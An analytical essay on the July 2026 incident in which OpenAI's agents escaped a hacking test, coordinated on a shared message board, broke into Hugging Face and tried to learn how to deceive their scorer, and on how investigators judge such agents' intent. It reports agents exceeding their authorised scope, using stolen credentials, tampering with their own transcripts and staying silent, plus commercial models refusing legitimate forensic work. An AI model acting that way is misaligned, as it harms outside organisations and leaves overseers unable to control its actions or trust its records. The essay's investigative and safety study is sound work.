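Responders traced the activity to an account on an outside storage service, where the agents had been keeping files. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. Its investigators had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account.

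The hostname is the strongest evidence of the three matches, because an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to leave the name of an OpenAI server in Hugging Face's records. Another intruder could have produced the other two matches. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, where others could have found them too, and the storage account belonged to a stranger whose password had also leaked. OpenAI writes only that the matching credentials made it "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident.

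A hostname identifies a machine but not who was controlling it. A hacker who had taken over OpenAI's server could have left the same name, and the makers of Olympic Destroyer even planted evidence implicating someone else. OpenAI could check for this because it had records of the test runs, and in a later report it traced the steps of the break-in to particular runs and to two models. OpenAI says outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, validated its key findings. These advisers were working for OpenAI, but Hugging Face had reconstructed the intrusion from its own side and could have objected if the accounts had conflicted.

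The companies' first public accounts seemed to conflict. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that they described materially different entry routes. OpenAI's August report includes both routes, so each company had apparently described the part it knew best. Investigators who compared only the first accounts could have concluded that there were two incidents.

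OpenAI's announcement of 21 July was also misleading about how the company found out. OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true of the alert on 19 July, but the company needed Hugging Face's answers to connect that activity with the break-in. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, wrote on 29 July that nobody outside the company knew exactly when OpenAI had realised its models were responsible. The talk at Black Hat gave the date a week later.

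### What Hugging Face got right on 16 July

Hugging Face had good evidence that it was dealing with agents. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The average of nearly three a minute for four and a half days is too high for one person, but not for a team or an ordinary program. The pattern of the actions was more informative than their number. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, co-founder Thomas Wolf said that the security team saw many attempts at once, some of them clumsy, and that this unusual activity soon ruled out an ordinary human attack.

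The methods used in the break-in were poor evidence of who was responsible, because a criminal's agent and an agent in a laboratory test could both have used them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the operator's speed and autonomy as new, rather than its methods.

| Hugging Face's position on 16 July | Later findings |
|---|---|
| Somebody had broken into its production systems | Correct |
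| AI agents had carried out the intrusion | Correct |
| The agents seemed to use a tool built for security research | Largely correct: they were taking a test of hacking skill |
| The model was either a commercial one tricked into ignoring its rules or a freely downloadable one without restrictions | Wrong: OpenAI was running its own GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype with reduced safeguards |
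| An attacker was using the agents against Hugging Face | Wrong: no person had ordered the break-in |
| There was no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and checks found its published software clean | Still the finding in its later reconstruction |

Hugging Face wrote of an "attacker" and an "adversary", and said that the incident matched a scenario the industry had been predicting, though it did not state outright that a hostile outsider had sent the agents. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, explained the assumption in August in CBS News' *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026). He says that people who talk about a cyberattack think of nation states and hacker groups, not of a company like OpenAI.

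Heuer's method of competing hypotheses is meant to prevent this mistake. Hugging Face considered two kinds of model and left out the true one, a developer's own model with its safeguards reduced for a test. OpenAI left out the same explanation when it approached Hugging Face as a possible victim. According to the disclosure, the agent was running on a security-research tool, which was a weak clue that it might have escaped from security research. Criminals can use such tools too, but the clue was a reason to include an escaped test among the hypotheses.

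The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link with ExploitGym or a similar test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. A gang looking for something to sell would have had little use for them. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Forlini that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it asked the service only to simulate the command.

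Hugging Face's early suggestion that somebody was trying to mislead its investigators also now looks doubtful. It wrote that its analysis had separated genuine harm from "decoy activity", but later reported that most of the actions had failed. Thousands of failed attempts can look like deliberate decoys in a log. The failures alone don't show that anyone meant to deceive, though some of the activity may still have been deceptive.

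Hugging Face's wrong assumption that it faced an attacker did not harm its own response. The company closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials, and it would have had to do all this even if it had known that the agents came from a test. But only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source, and they were still running on 19 July. Meanwhile, other victims did not know what had happened either. By 28 July, OpenAI had identified four accounts on four outside services that its models had entered during the incident.

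The commercial AI models that Hugging Face's investigators first used to read the logs unexpectedly refused much of the work, because the models' safety rules could not distinguish studying an attack from preparing one. The investigators switched to a model they could run on their own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. With that model, they finished in hours work that they would normally expect to take days.

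### "No malicious intent"

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Delangue said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, The Record reported. His statement is about the company and its staff, and leaves open what the agents were trying to do. Neither company had finished investigating when he made it, and Hugging Face was working closely with OpenAI, which had promised Hugging Face wider access to its models. But Hugging Face was also the victim and had reason to be suspicious. OpenAI's conduct supports his view too, because a company that had ordered the break-in would hardly have asked its victim to revoke the stolen credentials.

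In August, Delangue compared the agents to a dishwasher that leaks or that somebody has filled with the wrong product. People let a machine work without checking each step, and engineers sometimes make mistakes. But he did not treat the absence of malice as an excuse, and said cyberattacks by agents must remain illegal and the companies that create them should be accountable. He also wanted companies to publish what their engineers asked the agents to do and the steps the agents took, so others could see whether a person, the surrounding system or the AI had made the mistake.

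Hugging Face's report to law enforcement was compatible with this view, since a victim does not have to establish intent before reporting a break-in. Delangue said the company had been obliged to make the report, and it did so before it knew of any connection with OpenAI. The Record reported that when OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

#### From security incident to lawsuit

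In July, OpenAI called the event an unprecedented cyber incident. In August, it wrote that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

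The two descriptions lead to different repairs. If the problem is security, OpenAI has to build a better sandbox. If it is misalignment, OpenAI also has to change how it trains the models. OpenAI says it is doing both. Both descriptions mostly leave out the staff who let the test continue, although their decisions were as necessary to the outcome as the flaws in the server.

Critics have concentrated on those decisions. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the story of machines going rogue distracts from the real problem, according to PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026). A coalition of 15 states blames a lack of safeguards and oversight, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's press release *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The press release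 also says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, but OpenAI describes it as a prototype that it used only internally and never intended to release. The difference matters for determining whether the failure lay in a product or in a laboratory.

California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta calling the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

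A company can foresee harm without wanting it, so Bonta's claim does not make the break-in an attack by OpenAI. If California proves its case, it will have shown that OpenAI took too little care, but Delangue could still be right that the company meant no harm.

California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that agents escaped containment more than 80 times, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026). IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. The complaint also says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such escapes by the time California sued. If both numbers are right, estimates based on public reports would have missed about two-thirds of the escapes.

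The complaint also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent left its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run went on for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. On this account, detection had improved since June, but the decision to stop was still slow. No court has tested these allegations.

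### How others classified similar events

The Chinese technology company Alibaba had faced a smaller version of the same problem while training an agent called ROME. Its firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the researchers first treated this as a conventional security incident, such as a badly configured firewall or an outside intruder.

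The violations recurred at irregular intervals. The researchers then compared the firewall log's timestamps with their records of the training runs, and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with periods when the agent was using tools and running code. They reclassified the incident as the agent's own unrequested behaviour. A single match would have been weak evidence, since a busy agent is often running code, but repeated matches across several runs are much harder to explain by chance.

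Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). By blaming the configuration, Anthropic classed the breaches as accidents. Anthropic ran the tests, so this was its own judgement rather than that of the three organisations. If one of them had noticed an intruder in April, it would have had little reason to suspect a test, and it would have been sensible to treat the event as an attack.

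California's complaint lists Australian government websites among the places where OpenAI's agents caused incidents, IBTimes UK reports. One case involved access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The complaint classifies the incidents as a loss of control by OpenAI. It does not give the Australian government's classification, which could reasonably differ. An agency that finds an unknown visitor in a health portal has to treat it as an intrusion, because the agency cannot see that the visitor came from a test.

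Alibaba could correct its first conclusion without outside help because it had both the firewall's log and the training records. Hugging Face had detailed logs of what the agents did in its systems, but OpenAI had the records that showed where the agents came from.

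## Judging what an AI agent intended

Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had a written record of the intruders' reasoning, which investigators of human attacks almost never get. An AI agent usually reasons in writing before it acts, and its transcript, the record of its actions and outputs, can include that reasoning. In July 2026 some agents wrote that they had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems, and entered them anyway. To treat this as evidence of intent, investigators need to know what intent means for a machine and how far they can trust what the machine wrote.

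The usual definitions don't settle whether the break-in was an accident or an attack. As far as anyone has shown, no person meant it to happen, which makes it an accident, but the agents deliberately gained access without permission, as attackers do. It helps to consider the people and the agents separately when deciding who was at fault and what to repair.

### A definition that can be tested

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intent by the reason for an action. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for it, provided the other action were certain to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she wouldn't bother if they were sure to grow anyway.

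A second example shows the difference between an aim and a side effect. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the garage is worth $30,000 to him and the insurer pays $50,000.

| | Bob burns the garage | Bob leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | Gains $20,000 | Gains nothing |
| If the insurer would pay in any case | Gains $20,000 | Gains $50,000 |
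| If something else would destroy the car in any case | Gains $20,000 | Gains nothing |

Leaving the garage alone becomes the better choice only if the insurer would pay in any case. Bob therefore intends to get the payment but not to destroy the car. The general test is whether

expected value of what the agent did ≤ expected value of the alternative, with the outcome fixed

The fixed outcomes must also be the smallest set that passes the test. Without this condition, the payment and the car together would pass, and the car would wrongly count as intended. Lawyers sometimes call a side effect intended if it was almost certain, but Ward and colleagues cover only outcomes the agent wanted, so what Bob knew about the car is a question of foresight.

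The definition includes means as well as ends. A robot that has to fetch coffee may first need to obtain beans and stop people from switching it off. If it does these things to get the coffee, it intends them too.

Investigators can't read an AI model's values directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a version based on behaviour, which fixes an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent then acts differently. They apply it to an agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not its aim. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route.

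They tried the same test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. When asked whether someone with a suspected heart attack should chew aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the question added that an ambulance was already coming, the model recommended aspirin. By this test, the model had intended its first answer to get the user an ambulance.

The test can also go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence was meant to change only what the user knew, but it probably also drew GPT-4's attention to what the text was about. This is a more likely explanation than the naive reading, which is that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

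#### Does the word add anything?

Some researchers avoid talking about the intentions of AI systems because they think "intent" adds nothing to a description of behaviour except a misleading comparison with people. Ward and colleagues cite Shanahan, who warns against words such as "believes" and "intends", and a paper on manipulation that describes a system only as acting "as if" it were pursuing an incentive.

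A thermostat shows why this objection is serious. It would leave the heating off if the room were sure to stay warm, so by the behavioural test it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, but they consider the definition more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

A claim about intent is useful for an agent that invents new ways to reach a goal, because it helps predict what the agent would do in other circumstances. It is superfluous for a thermostat, since an engineer can already predict what a thermostat will do from a description of its switch. If the agents broke into Hugging Face because they wanted to learn how OpenAI scored their test, that implies they would not have broken in if OpenAI had explained the scoring. Investigators could not infer this from a list of the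 agents' actions alone. An experiment could prove the claim wrong, and researchers could run it without deciding whether the agents feel or understand anything.

### The developer, the user and the agent

An agent's developer trains the model, and its user gives it a task. OpenAI did both in this case, but through different decisions. The four questions about a hostile act therefore need an answer for each:

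| | Developer: those who trained the models | User: those who ran the test | The agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the act deliberate? | They chose to train for persistence, not for break-ins | They chose to run a hacking test, not to attack Hugging Face | Yes, they planned the break-in together |
| Did someone entitled to authorise it do so? | No | No, they allowed attacks only on the test's own targets | No, and many wrote that it was out of scope |
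| Was the harm the aim? | No sign of it | No sign of it | Probably not; the break-in was a means |
| If not, did they foresee it? | Disputed | They had warnings of trouble, but not of this break-in | Some wrote about possible harm |

The developer's foresight is the hardest of these to judge. OpenAI writes that it trained the main model, an internal prototype, to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. After the incident, the company searched its training records and found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, gained access to the stored original, copied it and received the reward. Such cheating became more common as training went on. OpenAI did not want this, but it has known for a decade that AI systems find unintended ways to earn rewards.

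The people who ran the test told each agent to attack its target through one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. An agent that broke into a different company was not following those instructions, which is evidence that the testers did not intend the break-in.

The agents also received instructions from one another. Some may have treated these messages as orders, and a researcher told the outside investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate in certain cases. When agents instruct one another, asking what the user wanted is not enough, because an agent may be acting on a request that no person made or saw.

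### What the agents wrote

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI in July and August and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Their findings are in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

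OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a new message board on the package server and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

Many of the agents on the board had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. To pass, an agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove it had broken into its target. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could calculate the right one for any task.

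The agents had read a paper about the test and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they did not simply submit the flags they had calculated. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting those flags. Instead, hundreds of them tried to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it, and they broke into Hugging Face partly in the hope of finding clues.

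Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was not part of their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote that the exploit was out of scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The investigators searched between 10 and 30 transcripts for such remarks and found them often. They saw no agent conclude that the test's designers wanted it to attack Hugging Face.

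These remarks are good evidence that the agents had not simply misunderstood the limits of their task. An agent that thinks it has permission has no reason to write that it doesn't. But a model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its behaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites experiments in which researchers penalised models for writing about cheating, and the models learned to hide it. OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, which makes such hiding less likely here. The agents also made little effort to disguise their reasoning while working hard to disguise their actions.

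### Two accounts of the motive

OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. The researchers had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
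|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the first two reasons, so the accounts differ mostly about which was the main one. The sorting model classified the main reason as learning about the scorer for about 60% of the agents and as seeking solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully. They add that the two reasons were often hard to separate, because an agent might want another agent's record to see how the scorer had treated it.

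The agents could calculate flags, which supports the investigators' account. An agent that already has the answer gains nothing by stealing it, but may still have reason to find out how to make the answer look legitimate. One of the main organisers on the board also seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when other agents found no connection between the company's systems and the test.

OpenAI can point to what the agents took, which included private files from a related hacking test. It also found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved. That figure is about equally probable whether the agents were trying to steal solutions or fool the scorer, since an agent has the most reason to try either when it is stuck.

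The fall in activity at Hugging Face after 11 July is just as ambiguous. The agents had found little information about the scorer, which would explain the fall if that information was what they wanted. But many of them, including the chief coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, apparently because something outside their control ended their runs.

Neither account explains everything. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, so that others could learn from the result. This doesn't fit well with the idea that each agent wanted only a high score. But several of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

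#### An experiment that could decide

OpenAI could test for intent, as Ward and colleagues define it, by rerunning the agents on a sealed network with an imitation of Hugging Face and changing what the agents know.

| Change to the test | If they mainly wanted to understand the scorer | If they mainly wanted solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The agents receive the full code of a strict scorer | They leave Hugging Face alone | They still break in |
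| The agents can confirm that Hugging Face has no solutions, only material about scoring | They still break in | They leave Hugging Face alone |

The scorer in the first row must actually check for the specified flaw, and the agents must not be able to fool it. OpenAI's actual scorer would spoil the experiment, because agents that read its code would learn that a calculated flag was enough and would no longer need solutions either. If the agents left Hugging Face alone after either change, they probably needed both reasons to act. If they still broke in, either reason was enough or they had another one.

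Nobody outside OpenAI can run this experiment, and for now OpenAI apparently can't either. The company told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and closed it to researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved.

The right fix would depend on what the agents intended. If they wanted solutions, OpenAI could protect the answers better. If they wanted to deceive a scorer, removing impossible tasks and no longer rewarding deception in training would help more.

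### Base rates for agents

Telecom operators have to report serious outages whether or not an attack caused them, so regulators can work out what share were attacks. Nobody has comparable records for AI agents. In May 2026 METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Four AI companies supplied their most capable internal models and much of the information, so the list depends on what they noticed and chose to share. It also can't show how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many similar tasks the agents completed without trouble.

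*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looks for incidents in public sources instead. It studies scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers don't want, and points out that the behaviour seen in laboratory tests may not occur in ordinary use. With public sources, researchers don't have to rely on the companies, but these sources over-represent incidents that somebody noticed and thought worth publishing.

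Even within one well-documented incident, the share of agents that attacked depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were at most 3.5% of the total, but they were 58% of those that found the message board. The higher figure is more useful for predicting what an agent will do after meeting others that are already cheating, and the lower one for predicting how often a new test will go wrong.

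The 700 agents also count as one event, rather than 700 independent cases, when estimating how often a test leads to a break-in. Most ran on the same model and read the same messages, so a single early discovery could influence hundreds of them.

A victim needs another base rate, the share of AI-agent intrusions that no person ordered. Too few cases are known to estimate this share, so responders who suspect an escaped test can't reliably estimate how likely it is.

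### Records that agents can change

The agents under investigation could interfere with the transcripts, much as Stuxnet interfered with the readings at Natanz by showing operators normal values. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined, so that parts of the record no longer matched what had happened. All the alterations they found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out having missed less obvious ones.

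The agents' written reasoning suggests they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. This is some reassurance about their intent, but the altered records also mislead human readers.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitoring tools ultimately use. This seems to conflict with the investigators' finding that the transcripts they received contained false output. OpenAI may mean a different set of logs, or may have observed different attempts. The companies and researchers could settle this by comparing the 96 transcripts with the logs that the monitoring tools used.

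Investigators can still measure the agents' actions independently. Hugging Face kept its own logs, which the agents' alterations inside OpenAI could not affect. The investigators also picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had sent each one. From this they concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. They found that most transcripts lacked a small part of an agent's work, often because its computer had been reset.

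An investigator can only check whether an agent's stated reason fits what the agent did next, because there is no independent way to measure its reasons. For example, a log at Hugging Face can confirm that an agent copied a file, but not why.

The investigators' own tools raise a similar problem. The transcripts were far too long to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, at a cost of about $400,000. That model had taken part in the attack, so its analysis could be compromised too. The investigators noticed no lies but could not rule out deliberate deception. They also found that the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. A model from another developer would have been a better check, though it could have made the same kinds of mistake.

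METR warned in October that AI systems were beginning to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as critical security systems.

### Restraint

A human attacker who holds back may have good intentions or may only want to avoid discovery. An AI agent's transcripts let investigators look at its reason for holding back. One agent decided that the activity at Hugging Face was malicious and stayed out of it. Another had a key that could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines. It held back because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials.

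In a third case, an agent had gained access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset. It asked the board for consent, but another agent objected that writing to the owner would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea.

Such cases were rare, and they are weak evidence that the group meant well, but they are better evidence of what the agents could recognise. If one copy of a model can identify a limit and respect it, other copies probably can too, so ignorance is a less likely explanation for why they carried on. Copies of a model share their training, which makes this inference stronger than it would be for members of a human gang.

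The agents' silence is harder to interpret. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. Some wrote that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. An agent with no obvious way to contact anyone may stay silent whatever it intends. If developers gave every agent a simple way to report problems, investigators could infer more from silence.

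### Changing one condition and running it again

An engineer at Maroochy exposed an attacker by giving a pumping station a new number. Investigators of AI agents can go further because, unlike with a human suspect, they can put the same model back into the same situation and change a single sentence.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda used this method in 2025 to study shutdown resistance. Other researchers had reported that some AI models interfered with a command to shut them down while they were working through a set of problems, which looked like self-preservation. But the instructions left it unclear whether the model should finish the problems or accept the shutdown. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made it clear that accepting the shutdown came first, the models stopped resisting. A model trying to preserve itself would have had the same reason to resist under the clearer instructions, so confusion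 about the task is the more likely explanation.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a different case, because many of them wrote that they were exceeding their instructions. Clearer instructions might still have stopped them. OpenAI built a new test that measures how often a model attacks the surrounding systems during the hacking exercise. That rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model is given the same software and standing instructions as OpenAI's customers' agents.

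This result is useful for prevention but is weak evidence about motive. OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so we can't tell which change mattered. Besides, an agent trying to get solutions and one trying to understand the scorer might both follow an instruction to leave other systems alone.

The number of reruns also matters because the same agent may behave differently each time. If ten reruns produce no break-in, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 reruns without a break-in. If an incident emerged from the messages of 1,200 agents, each rerun has to include the whole group, which is expensive and requires a better sandbox than the one that failed.

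A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Reruns are therefore most convincing when investigators first reproduce the original misbehaviour. If the agents behave well even under the original conditions, their good behaviour after a change doesn't show that the change made a difference.

### Investigating motive and cause

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's announcement, METR called for thorough investigations of serious agent incidents, led or at least reviewed by independent researchers. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and working conditions produced those motives. It also wants them to ask whether the agents deceived people and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

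METR says investigators should be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also have a model retrained without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

The investigation at OpenAI met only part of this. Wijk and colleagues agreed with the company on seven questions to investigate, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have gone further. OpenAI itself answered the question about training, and no outsider has published a check of that answer. The company could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators write that they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

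METR also depends on good relations with AI companies, and its staff worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They say this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. A federal body with the power to demand documents and testimony would not need an invitation. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want one, because no US agency now has both the mandate and the expertise.

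Ezell and colleagues offer a scheme that doesn't require a verdict on intent. They sort causes into system factors, which come from the agent's design and training, contextual factors, which come from its task and surroundings, and cognitive errors, which are flaws in how it observes, understands, decides or acts. They also specify the records that investigators need. The scheme could be applied to the break-in like this:

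| Kind of cause | At OpenAI | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training that rewarded persistence and some cheating | Documentation of the training, and access to the model |
| Contextual | Impossible tasks, a shared package server, messages from other agents | Task instructions, and information about the server |
| Cognitive | The false belief that a scorer would read the transcripts; the decision to go beyond the task | Activity logs, including written reasoning |

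Each row lists a cause that a different party would have to fix, and all three causes can be present at once. This makes the scheme more practical than arguing over whether the agents were malicious. Its weakness is that the third row combines two different problems, and investigators have to return to the question of intent to tell them apart. An agent that misunderstands a scorer needs better information, but one that understands its limits and ignores them may use that information to break them more effectively.

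Ezell and colleagues also note that public databases of AI incidents usually lack sensitive records such as an agent's reasoning. Developers should therefore keep these records and give them to investigators on request. If a company deletes the reasoning after a week, investigators can't use it later to work out what the agents were trying to do.

### An accident that looks like another state's attack

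OpenAI and Hugging Face could compare their records within a day of OpenAI's request, because both wanted to know what had happened. Two rival governments would find this much harder. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported.

Suppose AI agents escape from a test at an American company and break into a Chinese ministry. The ministry would see a fast, skilled intrusion from American addresses that used stolen passwords and avoided automated detection. It would probably see much the same thing if an American intelligence agency had sent the agents. Its analysts would start from what they know of past spying, so they would have good reason to suspect the American government. If the ministry responded with its own intrusion, the Americans might mistake it for an unprovoked attack.

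A call through the channel could supply the missing explanation, as a call to the contractor would have done in Illinois. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so the statement alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The American side would need to offer something an attacker would not want to give up. It could hand over every stolen password it knew of and name the compromised accounts the ministry had not yet found. OpenAI did something similar when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. A spy could still protect some of its access this way, but it would have to sacrifice the rest.

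A government may also deny involvement in good faith and be wrong. OpenAI took nine days to connect the break-in with its own test. If Beijing had asked Washington about such an intrusion in the first week, an honest American official might have denied any involvement, and a later correction would then have made the denial look like a lie. It is safer for the official to say at first that the government is asking its AI laboratories to search their logs for particular addresses and account names, and will call back at a fixed time.

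The agents' instructions and transcripts would be the best evidence that no person ordered the intrusion, but companies are reluctant to share them. OpenAI let even the investigators it had invited publish only thirty excerpts of the agents' original reasoning. A rival government would probably get less, and might suspect that the excerpts were forged. The laboratory could instead stop the agents at an agreed minute while the ministry watched its own logs. If the intrusion ended then, the ministry would know who controlled the agents, though not whether anyone had told them to break in.
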